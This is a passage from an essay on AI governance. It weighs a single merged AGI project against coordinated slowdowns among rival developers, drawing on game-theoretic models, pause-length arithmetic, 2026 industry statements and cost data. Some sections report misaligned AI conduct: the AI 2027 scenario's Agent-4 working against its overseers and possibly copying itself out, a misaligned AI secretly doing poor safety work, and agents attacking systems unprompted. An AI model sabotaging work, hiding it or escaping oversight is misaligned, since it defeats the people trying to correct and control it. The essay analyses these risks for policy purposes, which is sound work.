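The first premise is a forecast and may be wrong. If it is right, the argument's weak point is the last step, because merging is only one way to stop rivals from overtaking.

### Why time is worth most at the threshold

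Hadshar and Davidson, writing for Forethought, say the crucial period is between human-level and superintelligent AI, when AI first threatens humanity's survival. *Distillation of the ai2040 alignment roadmap* explains the timing more fully, summarizing a plan for a careful company that leads its rivals by 1 to 12 months. Under this plan, the company should pause when its AIs are just capable enough to take over AI research and safety research from people. If it pauses much earlier, the AIs can't help much with the safety work, and researchers can only study systems weaker than the ones they worry about. If it pauses later, people may no longer be able to control the AIs.

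If AIs made safety research 20 times faster, a one-month pause would be worth 20 months of ordinary work. The real gain would probably be smaller, because people would have to understand and check the results. According to the plan, this human review would probably become the main limit on the speed of the work.

The plan also involves some risk of losing control on the way to the threshold, in order to gain more time there. Even with that time, a takeover by misaligned AI is arguably the most likely outcome, according to the plan, because a few months may be far too little. Greenblatt (2025), in *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, compares how much time different levels of political support could provide. A leading company alone might have 2 to 9 months, the US government could secure 1 to 3 years, and strong international cooperation could allow 10 years.

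### Breathing space from a monopoly

In January 2026, Forethought published MacAskill's design for an international project that would have at least a short-term monopoly on AGI. He wants the monopoly to give the project "breathing space" to slow down while AI is rapidly improving itself. He thinks being able to pause for even a few months at a time could be hugely valuable. The project could also use the time to develop the less dangerous uses of AI first and ban some of the worst ones.

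To get decisively ahead, the project would pay for training runs perhaps 3 or 10 times as large as anyone would otherwise attempt. This would make AGI arrive sooner, which MacAskill would gladly accept if the developers gained more control over when to stop and start. The drawback is that everyone would have less time to prepare before the threshold, in exchange for more time at it.

If China stayed out, the project could pause only for as long as its lead over China lasted.

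### The slowdown in *AI 2027*

The best-known story about such a pause is one of the two endings of *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario from the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group. A fictional American company, OpenBrain, uses an AI called Agent-4 for most of its research. The company's safety team finds signs that Agent-4 is working against them, but a Chinese company, DeepCent, is only two months behind. After a whistleblower leaks the team's memo, a committee of company and government representatives votes 6–4 to slow down.

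The researchers use the time to question separate, frozen copies of Agent-4 about its earlier work. The copies can't coordinate their answers, so they contradict each other. This gives OpenBrain enough evidence to shut Agent-4 down and train a replacement whose reasoning people can read. The replacement is safer but weaker, speeding up AI research 20 times, compared with 70 times for Agent-4.

The US president consolidates the American AGI projects only after the vote, as DeepCent catches up. The president uses emergency powers to shut down the projects of five other American companies and sell most of their computing power to OpenBrain, whose share of the world's AI computing power rises from 20 to 50 percent. OpenBrain and DeepCent are level by December 2027, and OpenBrain is slightly ahead again by February.

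The merger keeps the American rivals from overtaking OpenBrain and helps it rebuild the lead it has used up, though the pause was possible without it. The story doesn't include an agreement under which those rivals stay separate and also pause, so we can't tell from it whether that would have worked as well.

This ending is not a recommendation. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who co-wrote the scenario, called it a "terrifying path" in an interview with Luisa Rodriguez.

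### How long a project could pause

Suppose two American projects are one month apart, and the nearest Chinese rival is seven months behind the leader. The leader can pause until the closest rival that is still free to continue catches up:

| Arrangement | Closest rival still free to continue | Longest pause |
|---|---|---|
| The leader pauses alone | The other American project | 1 month |
| The two American projects merge | The Chinese project | 7 months |
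| An enforceable agreement binds both American projects | The Chinese project | 7 months |
| An enforceable agreement binds all three | None | No limit set by a rival |

Merging the two American projects gains six months, and so does binding them by agreement. The gain depends on every close rival stopping. If a third American company were three months behind the leader and stayed outside the merger or agreement, the pause would shrink to three months.

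A leading project would not want to use its whole lead on a pause, because a rival would have caught up by the time it resumed work. *Distillation of the ai2040 alignment roadmap* recommends using most of the lead and keeping some for the dangerous work that follows. For example, a project with a seven-month lead could pause for five months and keep two in reserve.

A seven-month American lead over China is realistic. According to Epoch AI, Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of 4 to 14. The leading American companies are much closer together. Their best models were about four points apart on Epoch AI's index in the spring, which is a gap of roughly two months, since eight points correspond to about four months.

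Estimates of the current gap vary. A reply to Abu Baker (2026), in *Mo Abu Baker's Shortform*, points out that Kimi K3.1 Pro was six months behind on Epoch AI's index at its release, about twice the 93 days that Raschka found with a different index. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) reported a record low performance gap of about 3 percent, but a small difference in scores can still take months to close. In late November, Ahmed (2026) reported in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that chip controls and a crackdown on copying could widen the gap to nine months.

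Even the lowest of these estimates allows a short pause. Abu Baker argues that the United States could slow down for a month without losing its lead, and that only Anthropic, OpenAI and perhaps Google would need to coordinate.

### Whether pooled computing power lengthens the lead

A merger could also lengthen the lead by combining the companies' chips, which a simple agreement to stop would not do. How much this helps depends on when the companies merge and how China responds.

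Suppose the companies merge a year before the merged project reaches the threshold, and the project works 25 percent faster than its leading company did. It makes 15 months' worth of progress in 12, so its lead over China grows from seven months to ten. If the companies merge just before the threshold, they add almost nothing to the lead.

If China reacts to the merger by also working 25 percent faster, the gap is still seven months' worth of progress at the old speed, but China can cover it in 5.6 months. Both countries reach the threshold sooner, and the merged project has less time to pause there than two separate companies with an agreement would have had if China had kept to its old pace. Bureaucracy could also shorten the lead. If the merged project worked 10 percent slower for that year and China didn't speed up, the lead would fall to 5.8 months.

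These percentages are invented, and the true effect of pooling could be much larger, particularly once AIs do the research. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, argues that the real American advantage is computing power for AI, of which the United States has about nine times as much as China. More chips let a country run more AI researchers and experiments at once, so the advantage should matter more as AI improves. He concludes that pacing, or holding AI progress to a speed that safety work can match, may slow the United States little or not at all overall.

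Parrack considers the objection that China might pool its chips while the United States can't. But if six American developers shared the American chips equally, each would still have one and a half times as many as a Chinese project that had pooled all of China's. In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain has five times DeepCent's computing power after the consolidation, which means it already had about twice as much before. Pooling would help, but the United States doesn't seem to need it just to stay ahead.

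### Theft and copying

Theft could quickly erase most of a lead. If China stole the leader's newest model on the first day of a seven-month pause, the two countries would be almost level. In *AI 2027*, DeepCent is about six months behind OpenBrain until it steals one of OpenBrain's models, which cuts the gap to about two months. Kokotajlo told Rodriguez that a theft of this kind was "quite plausible."

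But a rival that depends on copying is also less able to keep advancing when the leader stops. For this reason, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) argue in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question* that it is better to ask how large the gap would be if the United States slowed down. They separate what Chinese developers achieve with their own chips, researchers and data from what those developers get from the United States through means such as chip smuggling, espionage and distillation (training a model on a better model's answers). *Distillation of the ai2040 alignment roadmap* notes that if China's progress came mostly from leaked models and methods, the United States would give up almost nothing by slowing down early.

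The United States could therefore lengthen its lead by making copying harder. Anthropic thinks that enforcing chip controls and stopping distillation might secure a lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028. Its estimate may be too optimistic, because it competes with the Chinese developers and so has a commercial interest in these measures. But if the estimate is roughly right, the measures would add more time than the merger in the example, and the American companies could stay separate. The companies would still have to stop each other from using up that time by racing.

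### A project founded to win might not stop

The arithmetic gives the longest pause a project *could* take. A government that created the project to beat China might not pause at all.

*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) quotes the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission's request for a program "dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. *America's Superintelligence Project* calls for a national project to choose carefully which abilities to develop and when, but says the project must balance this against an "imperative for speed" because of China.

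Politicians who might oversee such a project already talk this way. In September 2026, after Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on AI companies to slow down, House Speaker Mike Johnson said the United States would lose its edge over China under a moratorium. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent also stressed staying ahead, according to Qi (2026) in *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict*.

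The committee in *AI 2027* would also have voted against the pause if two members had changed their votes, and it acts only after the leak causes a public outcry. Researchers at a secret government site would probably find it harder to alert the public. Once the merged project regains its lead, the president chooses to race for a decisive victory over China instead of seeking a compromise. The scenario is fiction, but it shows how a project could build a lead for safety and then use it for something else.

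Regulation doesn't avoid the problem, because the same politicians would have to approve and enforce a binding rule for several companies. A single project has one advantage, since a director who wants to stop can give the order, while a pause among several companies fails if one refuses. But if the director doesn't want to stop, nobody outside the project has a comparable system they could use to show that the danger is real.

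MacAskill's Intelsat-style design deals with part of this by requiring a two-thirds majority to agree on the project's safety policy in advance. That would make it harder for one government to ignore the danger, provided the policy set clear conditions for stopping.

### A pause does not remove the systems that already exist

A developer that pauses training still has the AI that prompted the pause. In *AI 2027*, the committee at first votes to restrict Agent-4 rather than shut it down. Its half a million copies lose the shared memory they had used to coordinate, and they keep working under closer watch. If Agent-4 had already copied itself to computers elsewhere, the vote would have come too late.

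Switching off all the AIs would be safer, but it would waste much of the time gained. The pause is so valuable at this point because AIs can do safety research, but people don't yet trust these AIs. A misaligned one could deliberately do poor work and hide it. The developer, whether a single project or one of several companies, therefore needs ways to control untrustworthy AIs while using them.

The AI Futures Project now recommends a very long pause. In its scenario *AI 2040*, the United States and China delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) explains that the two countries would move nearly all AI chips to data centers that both could inspect. The existing companies would keep training models there, but only up to a capability limit that the two governments would raise together. In the mid-2030s they would stop at AIs about as capable as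 the most brilliant people, and then spend up to ten years using those AIs to solve alignment.

The planners expect to find 98.5 percent of existing chips. A country could hide the other 1.5 percent and secretly train a dangerous AI on them, although the planners calculate that this would take more than a decade. Chips and training methods would also keep improving, until a hidden group might need only a small computer. Treaties also break down, and Astral Codex Ten cites New START, the nuclear arms treaty between the United States and Russia, which expired in 2026, and the nuclear deal with Iran, which barely lasted two years.

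### If defense keeps pace

If defense were strong, a country would have less to fear from being overtaken, so it might be willing to pause for longer than its lead over a rival. But the rival could then cross the threshold carelessly and build a misaligned AI that nobody could contain. The pause would give the careful country time for its own alignment research, but it would not make the world much safer unless the country could persuade the rival to use the results.

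The argument for gaining time therefore holds even if defense is strong. Researchers need the time to learn how to align more capable systems, and they can't learn that from better vaccines or safer software. The argument would weaken only if other AIs could reliably contain a misaligned one.

But the argument supports a shared agreement to slow down more than it supports a single owner. Even people who make the strongest case for slowing down have proposed such agreements. Axios' *First look* (2026) reported that the AI Futures Project wants a "verified slowdown" with several companies in several countries. Scher, who argued for as few projects as possible, has since co-written *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), which proposes a treaty to halt dangerous advances until development can go ahead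 without catastrophic risk.

A merger of the American companies can allow a slowdown only until China catches up. An agreement between those companies has the same limit, but China could join it later without giving up control of its developers.

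## Whether rival developers can agree to slow down without merging

An agreement to slow down helps only if the companies keep it. The argument for a merger is that they wouldn't, because each company would rather race no matter what its rivals do. On this view, the only sure way to stop them racing each other is to turn them into one company. The argument doesn't depend on attackers, but it assumes that each company would race even if it trusted the others to slow down, and that may be false.

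### Two kinds of race

Suppose two companies can each race or slow down. Each gets 3 if both slow down and 1 if both race. A company that slows down while the other races gets 0. The outcome depends on how much the racing company gets in that case.

If racing against a company that has slowed down is worth 4, each company does better by racing, whatever the other does. Both therefore race and get 1 each, although each would get 3 if both slowed down. This is a prisoner's dilemma. Promises to slow down don't help, because each company would gain by breaking its promise even if it were certain that the other would keep its own.

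If a company gains less by racing ahead alone than by slowing down together with its rival, it does best by doing whatever it expects the rival to do, whether that is slowing down or racing. Game theorists call this an assurance game. The companies can get stuck in either outcome, and to reach the better one, where both slow down, each needs a good reason to believe that the other will.

The argument for a merger assumes that the companies face a prisoner's dilemma, but even then a merger isn't the only remedy. If a government fined each company 2 for racing, slowing down would be the better choice whatever the other company did. In an assurance game, the companies may not need the fine.

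### A model in which companies watch each other

In the race model of Armstrong and colleagues, each team chooses its level of safety once, but real companies can watch their rivals and change course. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can do this.

Each firm chooses at every moment how fast to develop its AI, from 0 (a pause) to 1 (full speed). A safety threshold rises at a fixed speed, g, between 0 and 1. The threshold represents how capable AI can be before it outruns alignment research and the institutions that deal with it. A disaster can happen only while at least one firm is above the threshold, and it would permanently end both firms' profits.

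At full speed, a firm's own progress makes its profits grow at a rate α, and its rival's progress reduces that growth by β. If both firms race, their profits each grow at a rate of α − β, which is positive because α is larger than β. They can also pace, which here means staying exactly at the threshold. Pacing is safe, but their profits then grow only at g(α − β).

In the simplest case, the risk of disaster above the threshold is a constant λ per year. If firms discount future profits at a rate r, a stream of profits that starts at 1 and grows at a rate x is worth 1/(r − x + λ) today. Racing together is therefore worth 1/(r − (α − β) + λ) to each firm, and pacing together is worth 1/(r − g(α − β)). Pacing is worth at least as much as racing when

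λ ≥ (1 − g)(α − β).

The right-hand side is the profit growth that each firm gives up when both pace. Suppose safety advances at half of full speed, so g is 0.5, and racing makes profits grow by 10 percent a year. Pacing then lowers each firm's profit growth by 5 percentage points, and it is worthwhile only if racing carries at least a 5 percent risk of disaster a year.

The threshold is higher for a leading firm that slows down while its rival keeps racing. The firm loses growth from its own progress, but its rival's progress hurts it as much as before, so it gains from slowing down only if λ is above (1 − g)α. If α is 30 percent and β is 20 percent, this threshold is 15 percent a year.

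The table uses these numbers and a discount rate of 15 percent. The values are in years of present profit.

| Yearly risk of disaster above the threshold | Value of racing together | Value of pacing together | What the firms can end up doing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 14.3 | 10 | Racing only |
| 6% | 9.1 | 10 | Racing or pacing |
| 10% | 6.7 | 10 | Racing or pacing |
| 20% | 4.0 | 10 | Pacing only |

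When the risk is between the two bars, the firms are in an assurance game. Both would be better off pacing, and they can keep it up if each threatens to race forever once the other speeds up. But if each expects the other to race, both will race. A firm may refuse to slow down first even when it has little to lose. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, a leader that slows down against a rival that never does loses only about 1.5 percent of its expected profits, but that loss is enough to make it race.

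Below the lower bar the firms also race, but they earn more by racing even after counting the risk to themselves, so this is not a prisoner's dilemma. Everyone else loses, because the firms in the model count only their own lost profits. A merger wouldn't fix that, because if the merged company earned the same combined profits, it would make the same comparison and race too.

The firms also have to start slowing down early enough. If safety has fallen too far behind, the leader would lose too much by waiting for it to catch up and will therefore never stop racing.

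The model leaves out several things that make agreement harder in practice. There are about ten frontier developers rather than two, and they disagree about the size of the risk. A company that believes the risk is 2 percent a year will want to race, even if its rival believes it is 10 percent. On the other hand, a company whose leaders care about the people a disaster would kill, as well as profits, would slow down at a lower risk than the formula implies.

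### How secrecy brings back the prisoner's dilemma

The analysis so far assumes that each firm can see how capable the other is. AI companies often use a new model internally for some time before they release it, so Fudenberg and Koh also consider what happens if a firm's progress stays hidden for a fixed period. In this version, new capabilities also bring no profit or risk until the firm deploys them.

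When a firm takes time to detect that its rival has started racing, the rival can build a lead while the firm is still pacing. The longer the delay, the bigger the lead and the more tempting it is to cheat. If the delay is too long, the firms face what is essentially a prisoner's dilemma, in which they cannot pace together even though both would prefer that to racing together.

The firms can tolerate more secrecy when the risk is higher. With the numbers in the table, pacing would hold at a risk of 10 percent a year even if each firm's progress stayed hidden for almost six years. At 6 percent, the limit is about one year, and at 5.5 percent it is six months. The numbers are invented, but secrecy seems to matter most when the firms are only just willing to slow down.

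A merger would end this kind of secrecy between the companies. Outside inspectors who report what each company has built would also end it, and Fudenberg and Koh recommend inspectors for this reason.

### How better defense can make companies race

In this model, better defense can make disaster more likely by making racing more profitable than pacing. Suppose that racing carries a risk of 8 percent a year and the two firms have managed to pace. Then defenders get better at containing AI that goes wrong, and the risk falls to 4 percent. This is below the 5 percent threshold, so both firms now earn more by racing. Pacing carried no risk of disaster in the model, but ten years of racing at 4 percent a year carries a total risk of about 33 percent.

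Fudenberg and Koh don't discuss defense, so this is an inference from their formula. It applies when defense reduces the risk, but not by enough. If defenders could reduce the risk to 0.1 percent a year, ten years of racing would carry a risk of only 1 percent, and nobody would need to slow down for this reason.

Faster progress on safety has the opposite effect on the firms' incentives. If g rises from 0.5 to 0.8, the lower bar falls from 5 percent to 2 percent, because firms that pace can now develop almost as fast as firms that race. A risk of 4 percent is then enough to make pacing worthwhile again, but the firms could still get stuck in a race because that risk is below the upper bar, which is now 6 percent.

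Alignment research and containment both reduce the danger. Alignment research also makes restraint less of a sacrifice, but containment can remove the motive for it. A government that improves containment would therefore have more reason to impose safety rules or heavy liability for contained accidents.

### What the companies said in 2026

Since mid-2026, the leading American AI companies have been finding out whether they can slow down together. In July, more than 1,100 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to slow down automated AI research. By September it had 1,386 signatories, including Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI.

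The signatories wrote that each company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. That could describe either a prisoner's dilemma or an assurance game, but some of their comments fit an assurance game better. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, signed because the statement "helps establish common knowledge" that coordination may be needed. Common knowledge means that everyone knows something and knows that the others know it too, which is very useful in an assurance game but doesn't help in a prisoner's dilemma. Schulman also wanted the companies to start designing ways to coordinate before the government got involved.

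By August there seemed to be a lull in the race between AI companies. Siegler (2026), in *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?*, compared it to a yellow flag in Formula 1, which means drivers must slow down and may not overtake. But the companies had no formal agreement, and a lull can have other causes.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), published on September 12, Amodei proposed a plan with three steps. First, each company would admit outside evaluators, which Anthropic promised to do regardless of what its rivals did. Next, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the speed of AI progress. Finally, democratic governments would seek agreements with authoritarian ones. Amodei thinks an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk.

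Dario Amodei's rivals endorsed the idea within hours. According to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026), Elon Musk, who heads xAI (now SpaceXAI), wrote "Dario is right" an hour later. OpenAI's Sam Altman agreed at 12:30 p.m. that the companies needed to pace the frontier, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind called the direction correct that evening. They agreed so suddenly because AI agents had, in several incidents, attacked computer systems without being asked to.

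These endorsements are weaker evidence than they seem, because in a prisoner's dilemma every company would like its rivals to slow down and so has a reason to praise the idea. David Sacks, a former Trump administration official, made a similar point when he dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. If they didn't, he wrote, their proposal was "just another bid for regulatory capture" or an election-season trick. He also argued that a slowdown would let China catch up, and Treasury Secretary Bessent likewise stressed staying ahead.

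### What they have done since

Anthropic has taken the most costly step so far. On November 30, Amodei announced that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Ortutay (2026) reported in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* that the delay wasn't a response to a particular incident. The announcement came eleven days after Anthropic's stock market debut and may have been unwelcome to its new shareholders.

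Anthropic also moved more than 100 technical employees from teams that advance its models' capabilities to safety work, according to Rojas (2026) in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*. It will now wait 14 days before using a new model to help improve future ones, as Gangwar (2026) reported in *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks*.

*Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei calling six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The pause is a substantial sign of good faith, but it adds little time, only about a ninth of the shorter of the two periods he had in mind in September.

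OpenAI promised in September to admit outside evaluators too. On the same day as Anthropic's announcement, OpenAI proposed shared safety standards and limits on how capable superintelligence should become relative to people. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, reported that AI companies would have to put safeguards in place before each increase in capability. OpenAI doesn't want a merger, and in *People must remain in control of the future* it lists preventing concentrated power among the benefits of competition.

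The main step Google, Meta and xAI have taken is to join the voluntary accord that President Trump and six companies signed at the White House on September 29. Mascellino (2026) reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that the signatories promised internal controls, audits and board oversight. These promises could make the companies more careful, but they don't require anyone to slow down. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." None of Anthropic's rivals is publicly known to have delayed a model in response to its announcement, though they have had less than a week.

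The US government was considering giving the accord legal force, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*, but so far it remains voluntary. Trump's Super Intelligence Force can't impose a slower pace either. The White House has taken steps toward a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei (2026) welcomes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. A hotline could help the two countries deal with an accident, but it wouldn't commit either of them to slowing down.

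China called the September proposals a "Cold War tactic," according to the headline of TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for 'Pacing The Frontier'*. Amodei accepts that the American companies can slow down only as much as their lead over China allows. He thinks the easiest agreement with China would be a ban on obviously dangerous uses of AI, such as making biological weapons. Tests before release would be harder to agree on, and a speed limit on AI that improves itself would be harder still.

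All this fits an assurance game in which the companies have only begun to reassure each other. It also fits a prisoner's dilemma in which one unusually cautious company has slowed down a little and the others have made promises that require little of them. If Anthropic's rivals get a chance to overtake it this winter, whether they take it will be a better test.

### Checking that a rival has slowed down

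Amodei considers outside evaluators the key to checking any promise to slow down. They would work inside each company with almost the same access as its employees. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) reported that the evaluators would have offices, access badges and company laptops. Government supervisors already sometimes work alongside bank staff in a similar way.

This kind of access would help with hidden progress. An evaluator who can see the company's internal models and training runs could tell rivals about a broken promise months before the company released anything. Anthropic has begun working with such evaluators.

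But it is easier to see a company's work than to decide whether the company has slowed down. A company that delays pretraining can use the same chips to give its existing model more practice at writing code or doing research. Its staff can also look for better training methods during the delay, then make up the lost time with a faster run. An agreement would have to say which of these activities count, and the evaluators would need to monitor all of them.

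If the evaluators' access is voluntary, a company that wants to break its promise can end that access first. Doing so would warn its rivals, but only if all the companies had agreed on what the evaluators may see and report. A company might reasonably worry about them revealing trade secrets, so the evaluators would have to report its pace without disclosing its methods.

A single project avoids these problems among the companies that join it, but Chinese developers would be just as hard to inspect as before. The evaluators might be more useful with China, because governments could offer Chinese inspectors a system that American companies had already tested on each other.

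### Antitrust law

Even companies that trust each other may not be legally free to agree to slow down. Competition law generally forbids rivals from agreeing to hold back their products, because cartels use such agreements to raise prices. An agreement to delay the next generation of AI models could look very similar to a cartel's. Amodei describes some of the most useful forms of coordination as "legally challenging" and says they will need government support.

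Altman, by contrast, said OpenAI didn't need to wait for legislation or an antitrust exemption before working on safety. The two positions are compatible because a company can delay its own model, admit evaluators and publish its safety standards without an agreement with its rivals. The legal risk is greater if several companies jointly decide how fast each may develop AI, and that step would matter most for a long slowdown.

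A good reason not to simply waive antitrust law is that a regulator can't conclude from companies' agreement to slow down that the danger is large. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, suppose that a rival's progress cancels almost everything a firm gains from its own, so that racing makes profits grow by only 1 percent a year instead of 10. The level of danger at which the firms would agree to slow down then falls from 5 percent to 0.5 percent. Real companies would also save a lot of money on chips, which gives them another reason to agree.

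In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) asks whether the industry should be allowed to regulate itself at all. He accepts that competition for customers and investors is dangerous, but points out that Amodei's company was winning the race when Amodei proposed slowing it down. A slowdown that the leaders design for themselves could easily protect them from smaller competitors.

The government could avoid much of this problem by setting the limit itself, after hearing from people who don't profit from it. The companies would then be obeying a rule rather than making a deal. Amodei now wants legislation that would block the training or release of models above certain capability levels unless safety and security had improved enough. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, supports much of the plan but calls Anthropic's idea of good safety practice "woefully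 inadequate," so a law based on that idea might still allow too much.

Antitrust law doesn't favor a merger over an agreement. A merger of all the leading American companies would permanently end all competition between them, while an agreement could cover only the most dangerous training and expire after a year. A government willing to allow the merger could allow the agreement instead.

### When a merger would make a difference

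Rival developers could coordinate a slowdown without merging. When the risk is low, a merged company with the same profits would race too. When the risk is very high, separate companies have reason to slow down on their own. A merger makes the most difference at intermediate levels of risk, where the companies would all prefer to slow down but don't trust each other or can't see what the others are doing. Inspections and an enforceable rule could also solve this problem.

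The companies haven't shown that they can slow down together without a government. In almost five months they have produced a great deal of agreement, some evaluators and one six-week delay. If one company near the frontier refused to slow down, the others could still give up. A voluntary merger has the same weakness, because a company that won't slow down probably won't agree to be bought either. Someone would have to force it, and a government with the power to force a company into a merger could force it to slow down instead.

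## Economies of scale in computing power and talent

Companies that agree to slow down still pay separately for much the same work. Each trains its own model on its own chips, with its own researchers. This leads to an argument for a single project that has more to do with economics than with danger:

1. Developing a frontier model costs a great deal, however many people end up using it.
2. Serving another customer costs little in comparison.
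3. So one developer can serve everyone for less than several could.
4. A single project could spend the savings on making AI safe.
5. So there should be a single project.

The first three steps are mostly right. The fourth is only something a project *could* do, and lower costs don't make it likely.

### When one producer is cheaper than several

Economists call an industry a natural monopoly if one firm can meet the whole demand at a lower total cost than two or more firms could. If C(q) is the cost of producing an amount q, and Q is the total demand, the condition is

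C(Q) < C(q₁) + C(q₂) + … + C(qₙ)

for every way of dividing Q among several firms. Water supply is a standard example, because a second company would have to lay a second set of pipes under the same streets.

Suppose each firm pays a fixed cost F plus c for every unit it produces. To produce Q units in total, one firm spends F + cQ, while n firms together spend nF + cQ, which is (n − 1)F more. By this reckoning, any industry with a fixed cost is a natural monopoly, even newspapers. The size of the saving from having one firm therefore matters more than whether an industry counts as a natural monopoly.

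The calculation also assumes that the firms' products are interchangeable and that a big firm is as efficient as a small one. Suppose instead that a firm becomes harder to run as it grows, which adds dq² to its costs. Two equal firms would then together spend 2F + cQ + dQ²/2, while one firm would spend F + cQ + dQ². One firm is cheaper only if F is greater than dQ²/2, so the natural monopoly ends if demand grows enough.

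Korinek and Vipra (2024) describe AI's costs in similar terms in *Concentrating Intelligence*. Developers pay a large fixed cost for pre-training, a much smaller one to adapt the model to each use, and relatively little to run it. The same model can edit text, plan a holiday and check computer code, so a developer can spread the cost of pre-training over many industries.

### What four companies pay to train similar models

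In 2025, OpenAI paid Microsoft $10.6 billion for research and development, according to the accounts reported in *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion* (Zitron, 2026). Zitron thinks this was most likely the cost of training models. OpenAI's cost of revenue, which is roughly what it paid to serve its customers, was $7.5 billion, and most of that also went to Microsoft.

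Suppose four companies each had these costs and served a quarter of the market. A single project would pay for development once but would still have to serve everyone:

| Yearly cost | Four companies | One project |
|---|---|---|
| Developing models | $42.4 billion | $10.6 billion |
| Serving customers | $30.0 billion | $30.0 billion |
| Total | $72.4 billion | $40.6 billion |

The single project saves $31.8 billion a year, or 44 percent. This is close to the most it could save on computing power, because the example assumes that all four companies do exactly the same development work.

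Sharing only final training runs would probably save AI companies a small part of what they spend on computing power for research and development. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on this computing power in 2024, but only about $500 million of it on the final training runs of the models it released. The rest went on work such as experiments, synthetic training data and unreleased models. Four companies like this would spend $20 billion, and sharing only the final runs would save $1.5 billion. If half of their other work were also the same, sharing that too would raise the saving to $8.25 billion. A merged project might keep many of the remaining experiments, since they could be testing different ideas.

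Serving customers also costs more than the phrase "cheap copies" suggests. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI split its computing power about evenly between development and serving customers in 2025, after using more of it for development in 2024. If demand in the example grew fivefold and development costs stayed the same, the saving would still be $31.8 billion, but only 17 percent of the total.

However, development costs are unlikely to stay the same. The computing power used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026) reports that Anthropic spent almost four times as much on computing, for training and serving combined, in the first half of 2026 as it had a year earlier.

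Korinek and Vipra wrote that simple extrapolation could lead to trillion-dollar models by the end of the decade. At that price, the world might be able to afford only one. But Poleg estimates in *The price of the frontier* that the most expensive training run up to July 2026 cost hundreds of millions of dollars, about ten times as much as GPT-4. Korinek and Vipra cite past cost growth of about threefold a year, and at that rate the cost of a run would rise from $500 million to about $40 billion in four years. Part of the gap between that and a trillion dollars may arise because Poleg counts hardware costs only for the share of the hardware's useful life that each run takes up. Even so, several companies could probably raise $40 billion.

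### Where the savings would go

A cheaper project is safer only if it spends the savings on safety research, better security or a longer lead. It could just as easily spend them on a bigger model. With the $42.4 billion that the four companies in the example spend on development, a single project could do four times as much development as any one of them. MacAskill's international project would do something like this to gain time for a pause. If a project trained the bigger model and didn't pause, the whole saving would go into faster progress.

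If the project spent a tenth of its savings on safety, that would be $3.2 billion a year, about three quarters of the $4.1 billion that Anthropic spent on training its models in 2025, according to press figures collected by Epoch AI. But a government could raise more without a merger, since requiring each of the four companies to spend a tenth of its development budget on safety would provide $4.2 billion.

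It is hard to know how much of an increase this would be, because there is no sound figure for the share of their effort that developers now give to safety. OpenAI's accounts separate research from marketing and administration, but not safety from other research. That line would be difficult to draw anyway, because training a model to follow instructions makes it both safer and easier to sell. A company could count such work as safety or as other research. Knowing that Anthropic recently moved technical staff to safety work isn't enough to work out its share either.

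A single project could also save money on things other than training. OpenAI spent $5.7 billion on sales and marketing in 2025, and a project without competitors would need to spend much less. But it would have less reason to keep its prices down, so customers might not see any of the savings. Governments usually deal with this problem in natural monopolies by regulating their prices.

### Pooling researchers

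Chips are easier to buy than expertise. Few people can do alignment research on frontier models, which requires knowing both how developers build these systems and how the systems might go wrong. These people now work for rival companies that keep trade secrets from each other. In a single project, they could work together on the most capable models.

Suppose three companies have 100 alignment researchers each, and 40 people in each company do the same work as 40 in each of the others. Together the companies get as much done as 220 researchers with no overlap. A merged project that kept everyone and removed all the duplication would get the work of 300. But if more than 80 researchers refused to join, it would get less done than the three separate companies.

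Some researchers would probably refuse to join a centralized project. MacAskill, in a proposal written for Forethought, says that the best American researchers might be reluctant to work for a government project, and that foreign ones might be nervous about helping the United States become wholly dominant. He expects an international project to recruit more easily. It might also have less trouble persuading staff to accept strict security. Working for an American project in a secure desert compound would be a lot to ask of someone who can earn a fortune elsewhere, although a ban on frontier training outside the project would leave them with fewer alternatives.

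The project would still attract people by having the most chips. Korinek and Vipra point out that researchers generally prefer employers with enough computing power for cutting-edge work. A government could help safety researchers without merging their employers, for example by paying for a shared computing center or requiring companies to let outside researchers work on their best models.

Duplication in research also isn't always wasteful. If two teams independently find that a training method makes models deceptive, we can be more confident in the result than if only one had. Teams that don't know what the others are doing are also more likely to try different things. The director of a single project could deliberately fund several approaches, but the choice of approaches would still depend on one person's judgment.

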